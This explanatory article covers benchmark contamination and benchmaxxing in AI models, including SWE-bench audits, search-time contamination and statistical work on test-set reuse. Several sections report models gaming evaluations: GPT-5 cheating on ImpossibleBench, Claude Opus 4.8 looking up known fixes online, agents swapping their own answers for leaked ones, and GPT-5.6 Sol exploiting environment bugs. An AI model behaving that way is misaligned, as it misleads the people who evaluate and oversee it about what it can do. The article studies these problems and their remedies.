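# Benchmark contamination and benchmaxxing in AI models

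## What a benchmark score claims and how it can mislead

Developers, buyers and journalists compare AI models by their scores on shared tests, called benchmarks. Benchmark contamination is any exposure of a model to a test's questions, answers or hidden checks that makes its score misleading. Benchmaxxing is tuning a model towards a particular test, for example with look-alike questions, so that its score overstates its wider ability. Most of these models are large language models, which learn to predict text from training data so large that outsiders can rarely tell which test questions it contains.

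### From test items to a score

A benchmark consists of a fixed set of items, an answer key and a scoring rule. HumanEval, a test of Python programming, has 164 items. Each gives the first line of a function and describes what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and the item counts as solved if the code passes a set of automatic checks. In a multiple-choice test, the answer key is a list of letters. The score is usually the percentage of items the model gets right.

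To run the test, an evaluator also needs a harness, which is the software around the model, including its prompts, tools, time limits and scoring code. Differences between harnesses change scores. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter post from a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, warns that choices at every stage make any two scores hard to compare. Even for GPQA Diamond, a well-established set of difficult science questions, common software libraries use different prompt wordings and settings for the randomness of the model's answers, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Hardware limits can also affect scores. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, under six resource settings after its engineers noticed that a strict memory limit could let a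 momentary spike abort an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

A model's score on those 164 Python functions matters only as an estimate of how often it would succeed on other tasks of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made this explicit by treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an imaginary, infinite population of similar questions. The model's average score on the sample is an estimate of its average over the whole population, which is the quantity of interest.

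The items must therefore be absent from the training data. A model that has trained on a question and its answer may answer it correctly from memory, which is no evidence about how it would do on questions it wasn't trained on, so the sample no longer represents the population.

Concluding that a model has the trait in a benchmark's name, such as "reasoning", from its success on unseen items requires a further inference. That inference depends on the test's construct validity, meaning whether it measures the trait it is named after. A test can lack construct validity even without contamination. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) disputes the common inference that rising scores mean large gains in capability on real-world tasks.

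### How precise a clean score is

Even a score free of contamination carries sampling error, because another sample of questions would have given a somewhat different result. For items marked right or wrong, Miller gives the standard error as

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n ),

where s is the score as a fraction and n the number of items. Take a model that gets 75% on 500 items. The calculation is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.019, or about 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 71% to 79%.

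A comparison between two models combines the errors in both scores. If both score near 75% on separate samples of 500 items, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, and a gap of less than about 5.4 points could easily be due to chance. The comparison is more precise when both models answer the same questions, because they tend to get the same ones wrong. If their item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to about 3.8 points under Miller's formula for paired comparisons. Many launch announcements present smaller gaps as meaningful.

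The simple formula also treats every item as independent, and often they are not. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage. When Miller allowed for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems that share templates. The standard deviation of the score across draws of 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from 10. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 Python code repositories, where the standard deviation was 7.1 points for 40 tasks drawn at random and 9.0 for 40 tasks drawn from two repositories.

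Published tables often leave all this out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that SWE-bench reports scores with no interval. The simple interval would still omit the effect of prompt wording. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such statistics, re-analysed one public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

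Sampling error can push a score up or down, and it shrinks as the test grows. Contamination mostly pushes scores up, and adding more items of the same kind doesn't fix it. Suppose a model can solve 60% of fresh tasks, but 200 of a benchmark's 500 items were in its training data and it gets all of those right. Its score is (200 + 180) / 500, or 76%. The standard error is 1.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 80%, well above the true 60%.

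### Four ways a score can mislead

Leakage is contamination in which the test items themselves enter the training data. It is like a pupil revising from old exam papers that happen to include this year's. His mark is worthless as a measure of what he knows, even if he didn't notice and wasn't trying to cheat.

Benchmaxxing does not require leaked test items. A model can instead be trained on imitations of the test questions, or on the exact answer format that the scoring code accepts. Similarly, a learner driver who practises only on the streets around the test centre may pass and still be lost on a motorway. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives an example from controlled training runs. Models trained on text selected to match a core group of common benchmarks did best on that core and fell behind on other tasks that the selection had not targeted.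 But text that matched a diverse range of benchmarks produced broadly capable models, so whether aiming at tests narrows a model's abilities depends largely on how varied those tests are.

Selective reporting can make a model look better than it is without changing the model itself. If a job applicant takes a typing test ten times and puts only her best result on her CV, the score is real but overstates her usual speed. A developer can do the same by publishing only the best of several runs, the best of several versions of a model, or the benchmarks on which the model does well.

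Finally, a model can look up the answers during the test. This became a practical concern with agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser. If the answers are online and the test harness allows internet access, an agent may find them, even if they were removed from the training data.

Leakage and looking up answers both count as contamination because they expose the model to the test's contents. Benchmaxxing and selective reporting can make a score misleading even if the test has stayed entirely secret.

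### The word "benchmaxxing"

The suffix "-maxxing" comes from "maxx", a respelling of "max", short for "maximise". It originated in the 2010s on incel forums, online communities of men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Their best-known coinage was "looksmaxxing", which means trying to improve one's appearance. The suffix spread through TikTok and other social media in the 2020s, and by 2024 people were attaching it to almost anything, often as a joke.

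"Benchmaxxing" was in use by August 2025. In *-maxxing*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) quotes a 4 August 2025 post on X in which Andrew Lamb defines the verb as adding optimisations that affect only benchmark results. Earlier uses may well exist. Wiktionary's entry, in the dictionary page *"benchmaxx" meaning in English*, derives the word from "benchmark" plus "-maxx" and labels it informal and derogatory.

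Usage varies, and many people apply the word to any of the four practices. The two quotations in the Wiktionary entry, both from December 2025, use it differently. The technology writer Ben Dickson counts direct training on benchmarks as one kind of benchmaxxing. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes a subtler practice, in which teams build training exercises close to the areas that benchmarks cover. Nick Heiner, who presented the work of the benchmark maker Surge at a conference, uses the word more broadly. His talk, *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (2026), covers memorised answers, chatty formatting designed to win votes, and the selective disclosure of results.

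*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 preprint, looks for test items in public base models (models after their first large training run on text, before they learn to follow instructions). It uses "benchmaxxing" more narrowly, only for optimisation without the test items, and calls leakage "benchleaking". The narrower sense is more useful because the two problems need different remedies. Removing every test item from the training data fixes leakage, but the developer can still benchmaxx.

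### How test items reach the training data by accident

Benchmark makers usually publish their items so that others can run the test. Copies then spread to other sites, where programs that crawl the web for training text collect them. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes this unintended overlap between training and test data as a particular problem for models trained on large web collections. Heiner points out that keeping public questions and answers out of training data takes active effort.

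Benchmark solutions can also enter training data in a less obvious way, through code repositories. SWE-bench Verified tests models on bugs from real public projects, which the maintainers fixed long ago. A developer who trains on the public history of those projects may include the solutions without using the benchmark's own files.

Research papers also expose benchmark questions, since they commonly print samples with their answers. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) note in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that major AI conferences take five to six months from submission to publication. The delay between a benchmark's creation and its wide adoption gives its contents time to enter training sets.

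Test items can also enter training data through synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. If the first model has memorised test items, it may reproduce them in different words. Some researchers in the survey by Cheng and colleagues count reworded or translated items as contamination too. These items are hard to remove because the standard filter matches runs of identical words and can miss a paraphrase.

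Cheng and colleagues describe how models can also be exposed to benchmark questions during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks, and after release, when models learn from their exchanges with users. Someone who tests a chatbot by pasting in a benchmark question may be adding that question to the next training set.

Finding a test item in a model's training data does not show how much the item helped, because a model can memorise an item and still gain little from it. The same survey cites experiments in which a model's use of leaked items depended on its size, its training settings and when the items appeared during training.

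### What rewards tuning on purpose

Misleading scores are not always accidental, because a high score brings money and attention. Companies now announce the state of the art mainly in press releases and blog posts. Baack and colleagues collected 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025 and found that they featured 231 different benchmarks. Only one developer used each of 63.2% of these benchmarks, which makes it hard to compare models across companies. The researchers concluded that companies feature benchmarks more for market positioning than for scientific measurement. The study left out longer technical documents, so its figures cover only the benchmarks companies advertise, and companies may measure a good deal more.

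Buyers add to the incentive to score well on famous benchmarks. Heiner argues that they treat a benchmark's popularity as a sign of its quality, because recognising a famous leaderboard is easier than judging its method, which takes expertise and time. He has an interest in the matter because Surge makes its own benchmarks, but the argument is plausible anyway. Investors may respond to the same scores. University of Richmond's *Word of the Week! Benchmark*, a teaching blog, says a firm that exaggerates its progress can gain customers and investment capital.

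The launch of Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how easy the tuning can be. Meta had entered a version of the model on LMArena, a site that ranks models by having people vote between pairs of anonymous answers. LMArena then said that Meta should have made clearer that this version was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said that it was "relatively easy" to tune a version that would rank near the top, and that the version Meta released had no such tuning and ranked lower (quoted in Willison, 2025).

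There is disagreement about how much a benchmark score still shows. The most sceptical view is that a high score on a public benchmark is now mainly a sign that the model had access to the answers. Others reply that rankings remain useful even where developers have reused the same test set for years, because inflated scores can still put the models in the right order. A third view is that preparing for the test is fair, and that comparing scores is informative as long as every model has had the same preparation.

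## The view that public scores now show access to the answers

The most sceptical view of benchmark scores is that they now show access to the answers, whether a model saw them in training or found them during the test. *AI in 2025*, an essay on the year's progress, takes a milder view, treating the apparent gains as an unknown mixture of real ability, hidden contamination and benchmaxxing. People who hold some form of this view often start from how models behave in ordinary use. Audits of coding benchmarks and records of what models did during tests provide more direct evidence.

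### Strong scores and weaker work

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked to him that models seem smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever agreed that the impact lagged far behind the test results and gave an everyday example. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model apologises and introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

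Sutskever suggested that the cause might lie in how companies choose training material. In the first large training run on text, companies simply used everything. Later training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, so somebody has to choose the tasks. He had heard that all the companies have teams producing them, and he thought these teams take inspiration from the benchmarks, perhaps inadvertently, because they want the model to look good at release. He compared the resulting model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career.

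Sutskever offered this hypothesis alongside another, that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. Economic effects could also be slow for reasons unrelated to benchmarks, such as the time firms take to change how they work. His account is about benchmaxxing, not leakage, and it also relies on poor transfer, meaning that skill gained on one kind of task carries over badly to others.

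Andrej Karpathy wrote in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published that December, that he had lost trust in benchmarks. Benchmarks usually need answers that a program can check, and so does reinforcement learning, so developers can model training tasks on almost any benchmark. But in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy also credits this kind of training with teaching models to break problems down in ways that look like reasoning, so it may also have made models more capable.

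In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter argues that a training process doesn't distinguish between solving a problem and cheating on it, so if cheating is the most effective way to score, the model will cheat. He cites ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tests by Zhong and colleagues that no program could pass without cheating. One test might require a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. GPT-5 passed by cheating in 76% of cases, the highest rate among the models tested.

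Reiter also blames the rewards for high scores. A software company would gain nothing by bypassing its own tests, because it wants working software. But he thinks AI vendors have noticed that their valuations don't fall when academics question their results. He would rather measure what models do for actual users, for instance through experiments on programmers' productivity, though he concedes that such experiments are very rare.

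### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Sceptics can also point to evidence that a particular model had seen a particular answer, which none of these arguments establishes. It comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a February 2026 audit of the version of the test that OpenAI itself had released.

For each task in SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a bug report and the code from before the project's maintainers fixed the bug, and has to write its own fix. The task counts as solved only if the code then passes every test in two sets of automatic tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and checks that the bug is fixed, while the other passes on the old code and checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

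The maintainers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that works. OpenAI knew about this problem when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. It had software engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, three to a task, and kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

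It audited 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow and demanded details of one particular solution. One set of tests looked for a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a working fix that used another name would fail.
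- In 26 tasks the tests were too wide and checked for things the description never asked for. In one, the maintainers had fixed three problems at once. The task described one of them, and the tests covered all three.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them came from Django, a framework for building websites. Its tests required a new option called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly request. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the option and said it was added around Django 4.1, the version in which it first appeared. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker have since reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro recalls hidden test rules. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites their paper, which has not been peer reviewed.

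OpenAI then looked for signs of exposure in its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For every task in the benchmark, it had GPT-5 question each model over 15 turns, adapting its approach to the answers. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the task the answer revealed. All three models reproduced the maintainers' fix, or exact wording from the task description, for at least some tasks. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training, stopped reporting its own scores and urged other developers to do the same.

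### From exposure to inflated scores

The audit is good evidence that all three models had trained on some of the material, but weaker evidence that their scores were far too high.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where one would expect to find faulty tests. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. On their own, tests that reject correct solutions make models look worse than they are. They support the sceptics' view only near the top of the scale. If all 82 tasks were impossible to solve honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and as models approach that limit, knowledge of the hidden requirements becomes one of the few remaining ways to gain points. This is a good reason to distrust the six-point rise before the audit, but a much weaker reason to distrust the earlier climb to 75%.

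GPT-5 could also have given away part of the answer in its questions, because it held the description, the maintainers' fix and the tests for every task it asked about. OpenAI used a second judge model to check for this in the cases rated as strong contamination, and staff reviewed the examples it published. Those examples differ in strength. The clearest is Gemini 3 Flash, which was given little more than a task's identifying label and produced the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2, which had a hint from the description, reproduced the two added lines word for word but put them earlier in the function than the maintainers had, which would change what the code does. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted lines that the maintainers' fix had deleted. Remembering them would have been little help in the real test, because the model would have been able to see them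 in the code.

OpenAI says that models which have seen a problem are more likely to solve it, but it doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall or estimate how many points prior exposure added. The 31 near-impossible tasks, worth 6.2 points, allow a rough calculation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists GPT-5.2 at 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 from memory, its score without them would be about 74%. This may overstate the effect of memory on those tasks, since a model can sometimes guess what a test requires, and an experienced Django programmer might also remember when an option was introduced. But the calculation leaves out any help that memory gave on the other 469. Measuring the whole effect takes controlled experiments, such as those in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer,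 Kazdan and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI had a stake in the question, since the same table puts Claude Opus 4.5 0.9 points ahead of GPT-5.2. But its evidence also counted against its own models, and other developers have similar doubts. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition, and warned that contamination may have inflated the score.

### SWE-bench Pro and its withdrawal

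OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the test's public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages rather than one. OpenAI had also checked the new test for contamination. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

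After the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, OpenAI carried out a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had picked out, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

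Some of the faults lowered scores. In one task, the instructions showed a single space at the start of a line but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. Other tests checked too little and let incomplete fixes through, which raised scores. The engineers considered inadequate checking the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks.

This audit was about broken tasks, and OpenAI reported no new evidence of leaked answers. But if the engineers were right, and every broken task was impossible except those whose tests checked too little, no model could honestly score more than about 75%. The best had reached 80.3%. The difference alone doesn't prove that answers leaked, because a broken task isn't always impossible. But at least one leading model could also pass by looking up the fix.

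### Looking up the fix

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain describes a study by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Its researchers had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, at the model's highest effort setting. The auditor didn't know which attempts had passed. It found that in 63% of the successful ones, Opus had retrieved the known fix rather than working one out. Most of the retrieved fixes came from the public web, and the rest came from the project history supplied with the task.

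Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness that removed the project history and blocked nearly all internet access. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The table gives the results at each model's highest listed setting.

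| Model | Usual harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the usual harness but by 6.0 in the strict one, so about three-fifths of the apparent progress disappears. Composer 2.5 drops from third place to last. These results are stronger evidence than either of OpenAI's audits that recent gains reflect access to answers, because Cursor removed that access and measured how the scores changed.

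The claim that public scores now show access to the answers goes too far. If Opus 4.8 had been unable to solve any of the tasks whose fixes it retrieved, its score on SWE-bench Pro would have fallen by about 55 points without access to those fixes. It fell by 14, so Opus could apparently have solved most of those tasks by itself.

The size of the drop depends on the set-up. Jain reports that models looked for known fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Cursor also used copies of the tasks made before the SWE-bench team removed the later project history. Blocking the internet may have cut models off from legitimate documentation too, although the tiny loss for Opus 4.6 suggests that this mattered little, at least for that model. Cursor has a commercial interest because it promotes its own private benchmark, but it published a result in which its own model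 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro.

Other developers have run into the same problem. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the score of a model the AI company was training jumped by 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger ones. Staff became suspicious because its results on other benchmarks had not improved to match, and they traced the jump to a flaw in the task set-up. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have found weaknesses in benchmarks' scoring code that can let a model earn points without solving the task.

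People had noticed the leaks in SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI recommended it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026), which describes a cleaned-up successor, cites a complaint about leakage posted on the original benchmark's public issue tracker in 2025.

### Search-time contamination in question-answering tests

The effect is much smaller in tests that ask factual or scientific questions. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. It occurs when an agent's web search turns up clues to an answer that come from the test itself. They logged every page retrieved by three search agents from the company Perplexity and looked mainly for pages from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The makers of some benchmarks restrict access to their files there, but other users had uploaded open copies.

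On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, the agents found such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on the science test GPQA. In some cases, the logs show that the agent dropped the answer it had worked out and used the one it had found. To check whether the agents' accuracy on these questions came from the copies or from the questions being easier, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%.

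The 15% fall applies only to the few questions for which an agent had found a copy, but Reiter cites it as though it applied to whole benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent found copies for 84 questions, so a 15-point fall on those would mean about 13 fewer correct answers, or half a point on the whole exam. That could matter between close rivals, since OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points, but it would not change the overall pattern of scores.

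The true effect could be larger, because Han and colleagues counted only Hugging Face pages with the benchmark's name in the address. When they limited the agents to web pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell. Some of that fall may come from excluding leaks on other sites, and some from losing legitimately useful pages. However, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, defined contamination more broadly, to include pages that reveal only a question's context or information about the benchmark. They found that contamination could inflate performance by up to 4% across six public benchmarks.

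BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark, tests whether an agent can find obscure facts online, so an evaluator can't prevent leaks by blocking the internet. Anthropic published its BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and corrected them in March, after a better detection system found answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. The system found 11 such answers in the version of the test where several agents work together. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and Opus still got 8 right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the single-agent version, Anthropic marked three suspect answers wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

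The difference in scale probably comes from how the tests are made. Every SWE-bench task has a published fix, while an agent answering a newly written exam question has to come across a stray copy.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can also make a result impossible to interpret. This happened in June, when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete in half its attempts. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

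METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. The estimate of the time horizon then depended on what METR did with those attempts:

- METR normally treats them as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. This is too low if the model could have done some of the tasks honestly.
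- Treating them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. It also gives the model credit for work it didn't do.
- Leaving them out may sound like a fair compromise, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.

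The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of attempts. Cursor's results for Opus 4.8 suggest a model may cheat on many tasks it could have solved, which would make the lowest estimate too low. Nobody has shown this holds for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

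## The view that rankings remain useful despite reused test sets

A benchmark can rank models correctly even if every score on it is too high. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks on this ground. In an essay for the institute, he calls model rankings, rather than scores, the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. His book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), presents the mathematics and experiments behind this claim.

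Hardt agrees with the sceptics that benchmarks encourage gaming and that scores give a skewed picture of what models can do. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an October interview, describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, and quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". The mistake was to ignore the standard statistical advice to lock a test set away until the final measurement. Machine learning researchers instead published their test sets and measured against them for years. Hardt wants to explain why the field made progress anyway.

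### Why the order can be right when the scores are wrong

Machine learning researchers usually split a collection of examples into a training set, which they use to build a model, and a test set, which they use to measure it. A new method wins acceptance largely by beating the best earlier result on the same test set. Hardt calls this the "iron rule" of the field, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025). Benjamin Recht, who has worked with Hardt on this subject, writes in *Benchmarking Culture*, a post on his blog argmin, that machine learning has no foundation beyond evaluation. Under the iron rule, researchers mainly need to know whether the new method is better than the old one, and the exact scores matter much less.

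If the answer key of a yes/no test is wrong for a random 10% of the items, a model that is actually right 90% of the time will score about 82%, and one that is right 80% of the time about 74%. The models are still ranked correctly even though both scores are wrong. The same reasoning affects how to build a test. According to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page on the work of Hardt's group, a benchmark maker with unreliable annotators should use only one label per item, which leaves more effort for labelling further items.

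Hardt also points to rankings that carried over from one test to another. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, as they do on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. Researchers then built ImageNot, a set of noisy web data the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking stayed the same, although the accuracies changed.

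A correct ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough for a particular job. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* describes interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025) with practitioners, all of whom used benchmarks to compare models. Academics considered public benchmarks suitable for tracking research, but those in product and policy often found them inadequate for substantive decisions.

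### How reuse biases a test set

Suppose an organiser scores k submissions on n test items. If the competitors fix all their submissions before seeing any score, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n).

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives √( ln(40k) / 2n ). Because k is inside a logarithm, the bound on the worst error grows slowly as submissions increase. On 4,000 items, the bound is 2.1 percentage points for one submission, 3.6 for a thousand and 4.7 for a million.

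This guarantee fails once people use earlier scores to design later submissions. They keep the changes that raised the score, and some of those changes helped only because of the particular items in the test. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can happen without leaked answers or any intention to cheat. Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* that the worst error can then grow like the square root of k/n, using an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject.

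In a hypothetical contest with 4,000 yes/no questions, a competitor submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Their scores average about 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. She keeps the roughly 500 lists that beat 50%, which average about 50.6%. Her final submission answers each question the way most of these lists did.

On any one question, each of the lists she kept is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. But the vote combines 500 of them, so the final submission scores about 61%. It would score 50% on new questions. If she had entered only the best of her 1,000 lists, she would have scored about 52.6%. With 4,000 lists the vote would reach about 71%, so quadrupling the submissions roughly doubles the false gain.

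Blum and Hardt simulated this attack with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The submission's leaderboard score rose well above its true value, while its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed at about 50%. Rounding the published scores doesn't prevent the attack unless the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n, where n is the number of public labels, or 1.6 percentage points in this case.

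There is also a limit to how long a test set can stay reliable. Hardt (2017) explains in *Climbing a shaky ladder* that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, no efficient method can give valid answers to more than about n² adaptive questions about a sample of n items.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a defence called the Ladder. The organiser scores each submission as usual but publishes the result only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard shows the previous best again. The competitor with the random lists would learn little from most of them, because she could not tell lists that scored just above 50% from those that scored just below.

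With a margin of one point, a competitor's best score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions she makes. All her other submissions return a score she already has, which gives her little to adapt to. Blum and Hardt proved that, for k submissions and n test examples, the error is at most of the order of the cube root of (log k)/n, so the bound again depends on k only through its logarithm. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of the square root of (log k)/n. Hardt later narrowed the gap with a randomised version whose error shrinks like n^(−0.4) as the test grows, rather than n^(−1/3).

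An organiser may not know what margin to choose, so Blum and Hardt's practical version of the Ladder sets it at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They tested it on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. The ranking barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. The Ladder did no harm in that contest, but it could hardly have helped either, because there had been little overfitting.

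Competitors can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a related defence for data analysis in general, in which analysts may query the test set only through an algorithm that prevents any answer from depending much on a single item.

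### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examines how much damage reuse had done in practice, rather than in the worst case. After almost a decade of intense competition on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the researchers built a new test set for each. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from Flickr, the original source, that users had uploaded in a similar period. Crowd workers then followed the original instructions to pick out the photographs that showed the right object. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images and the new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000.

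Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, far more than sampling error could explain.

The models' order hardly changed. The best model on CIFAR-10 remained the best, and AlexNet, an early neural network, ranked 64th on both versions of ImageNet. On ImageNet, the first model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images, so chance could easily account for the change.

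Better models also tended to lose less accuracy. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy, minus 20.2 points. Two models with old scores of 70% and 80% would get about 57.5% and 68.6%, so the gap would widen from 10 points to 11.1. If the later models had owed their gains to tuning on the old images, the gap should have narrowed. This is weaker evidence than the stable order, because a harder test can spread out models that were close to the maximum on the old one, which could hide some overfitting.

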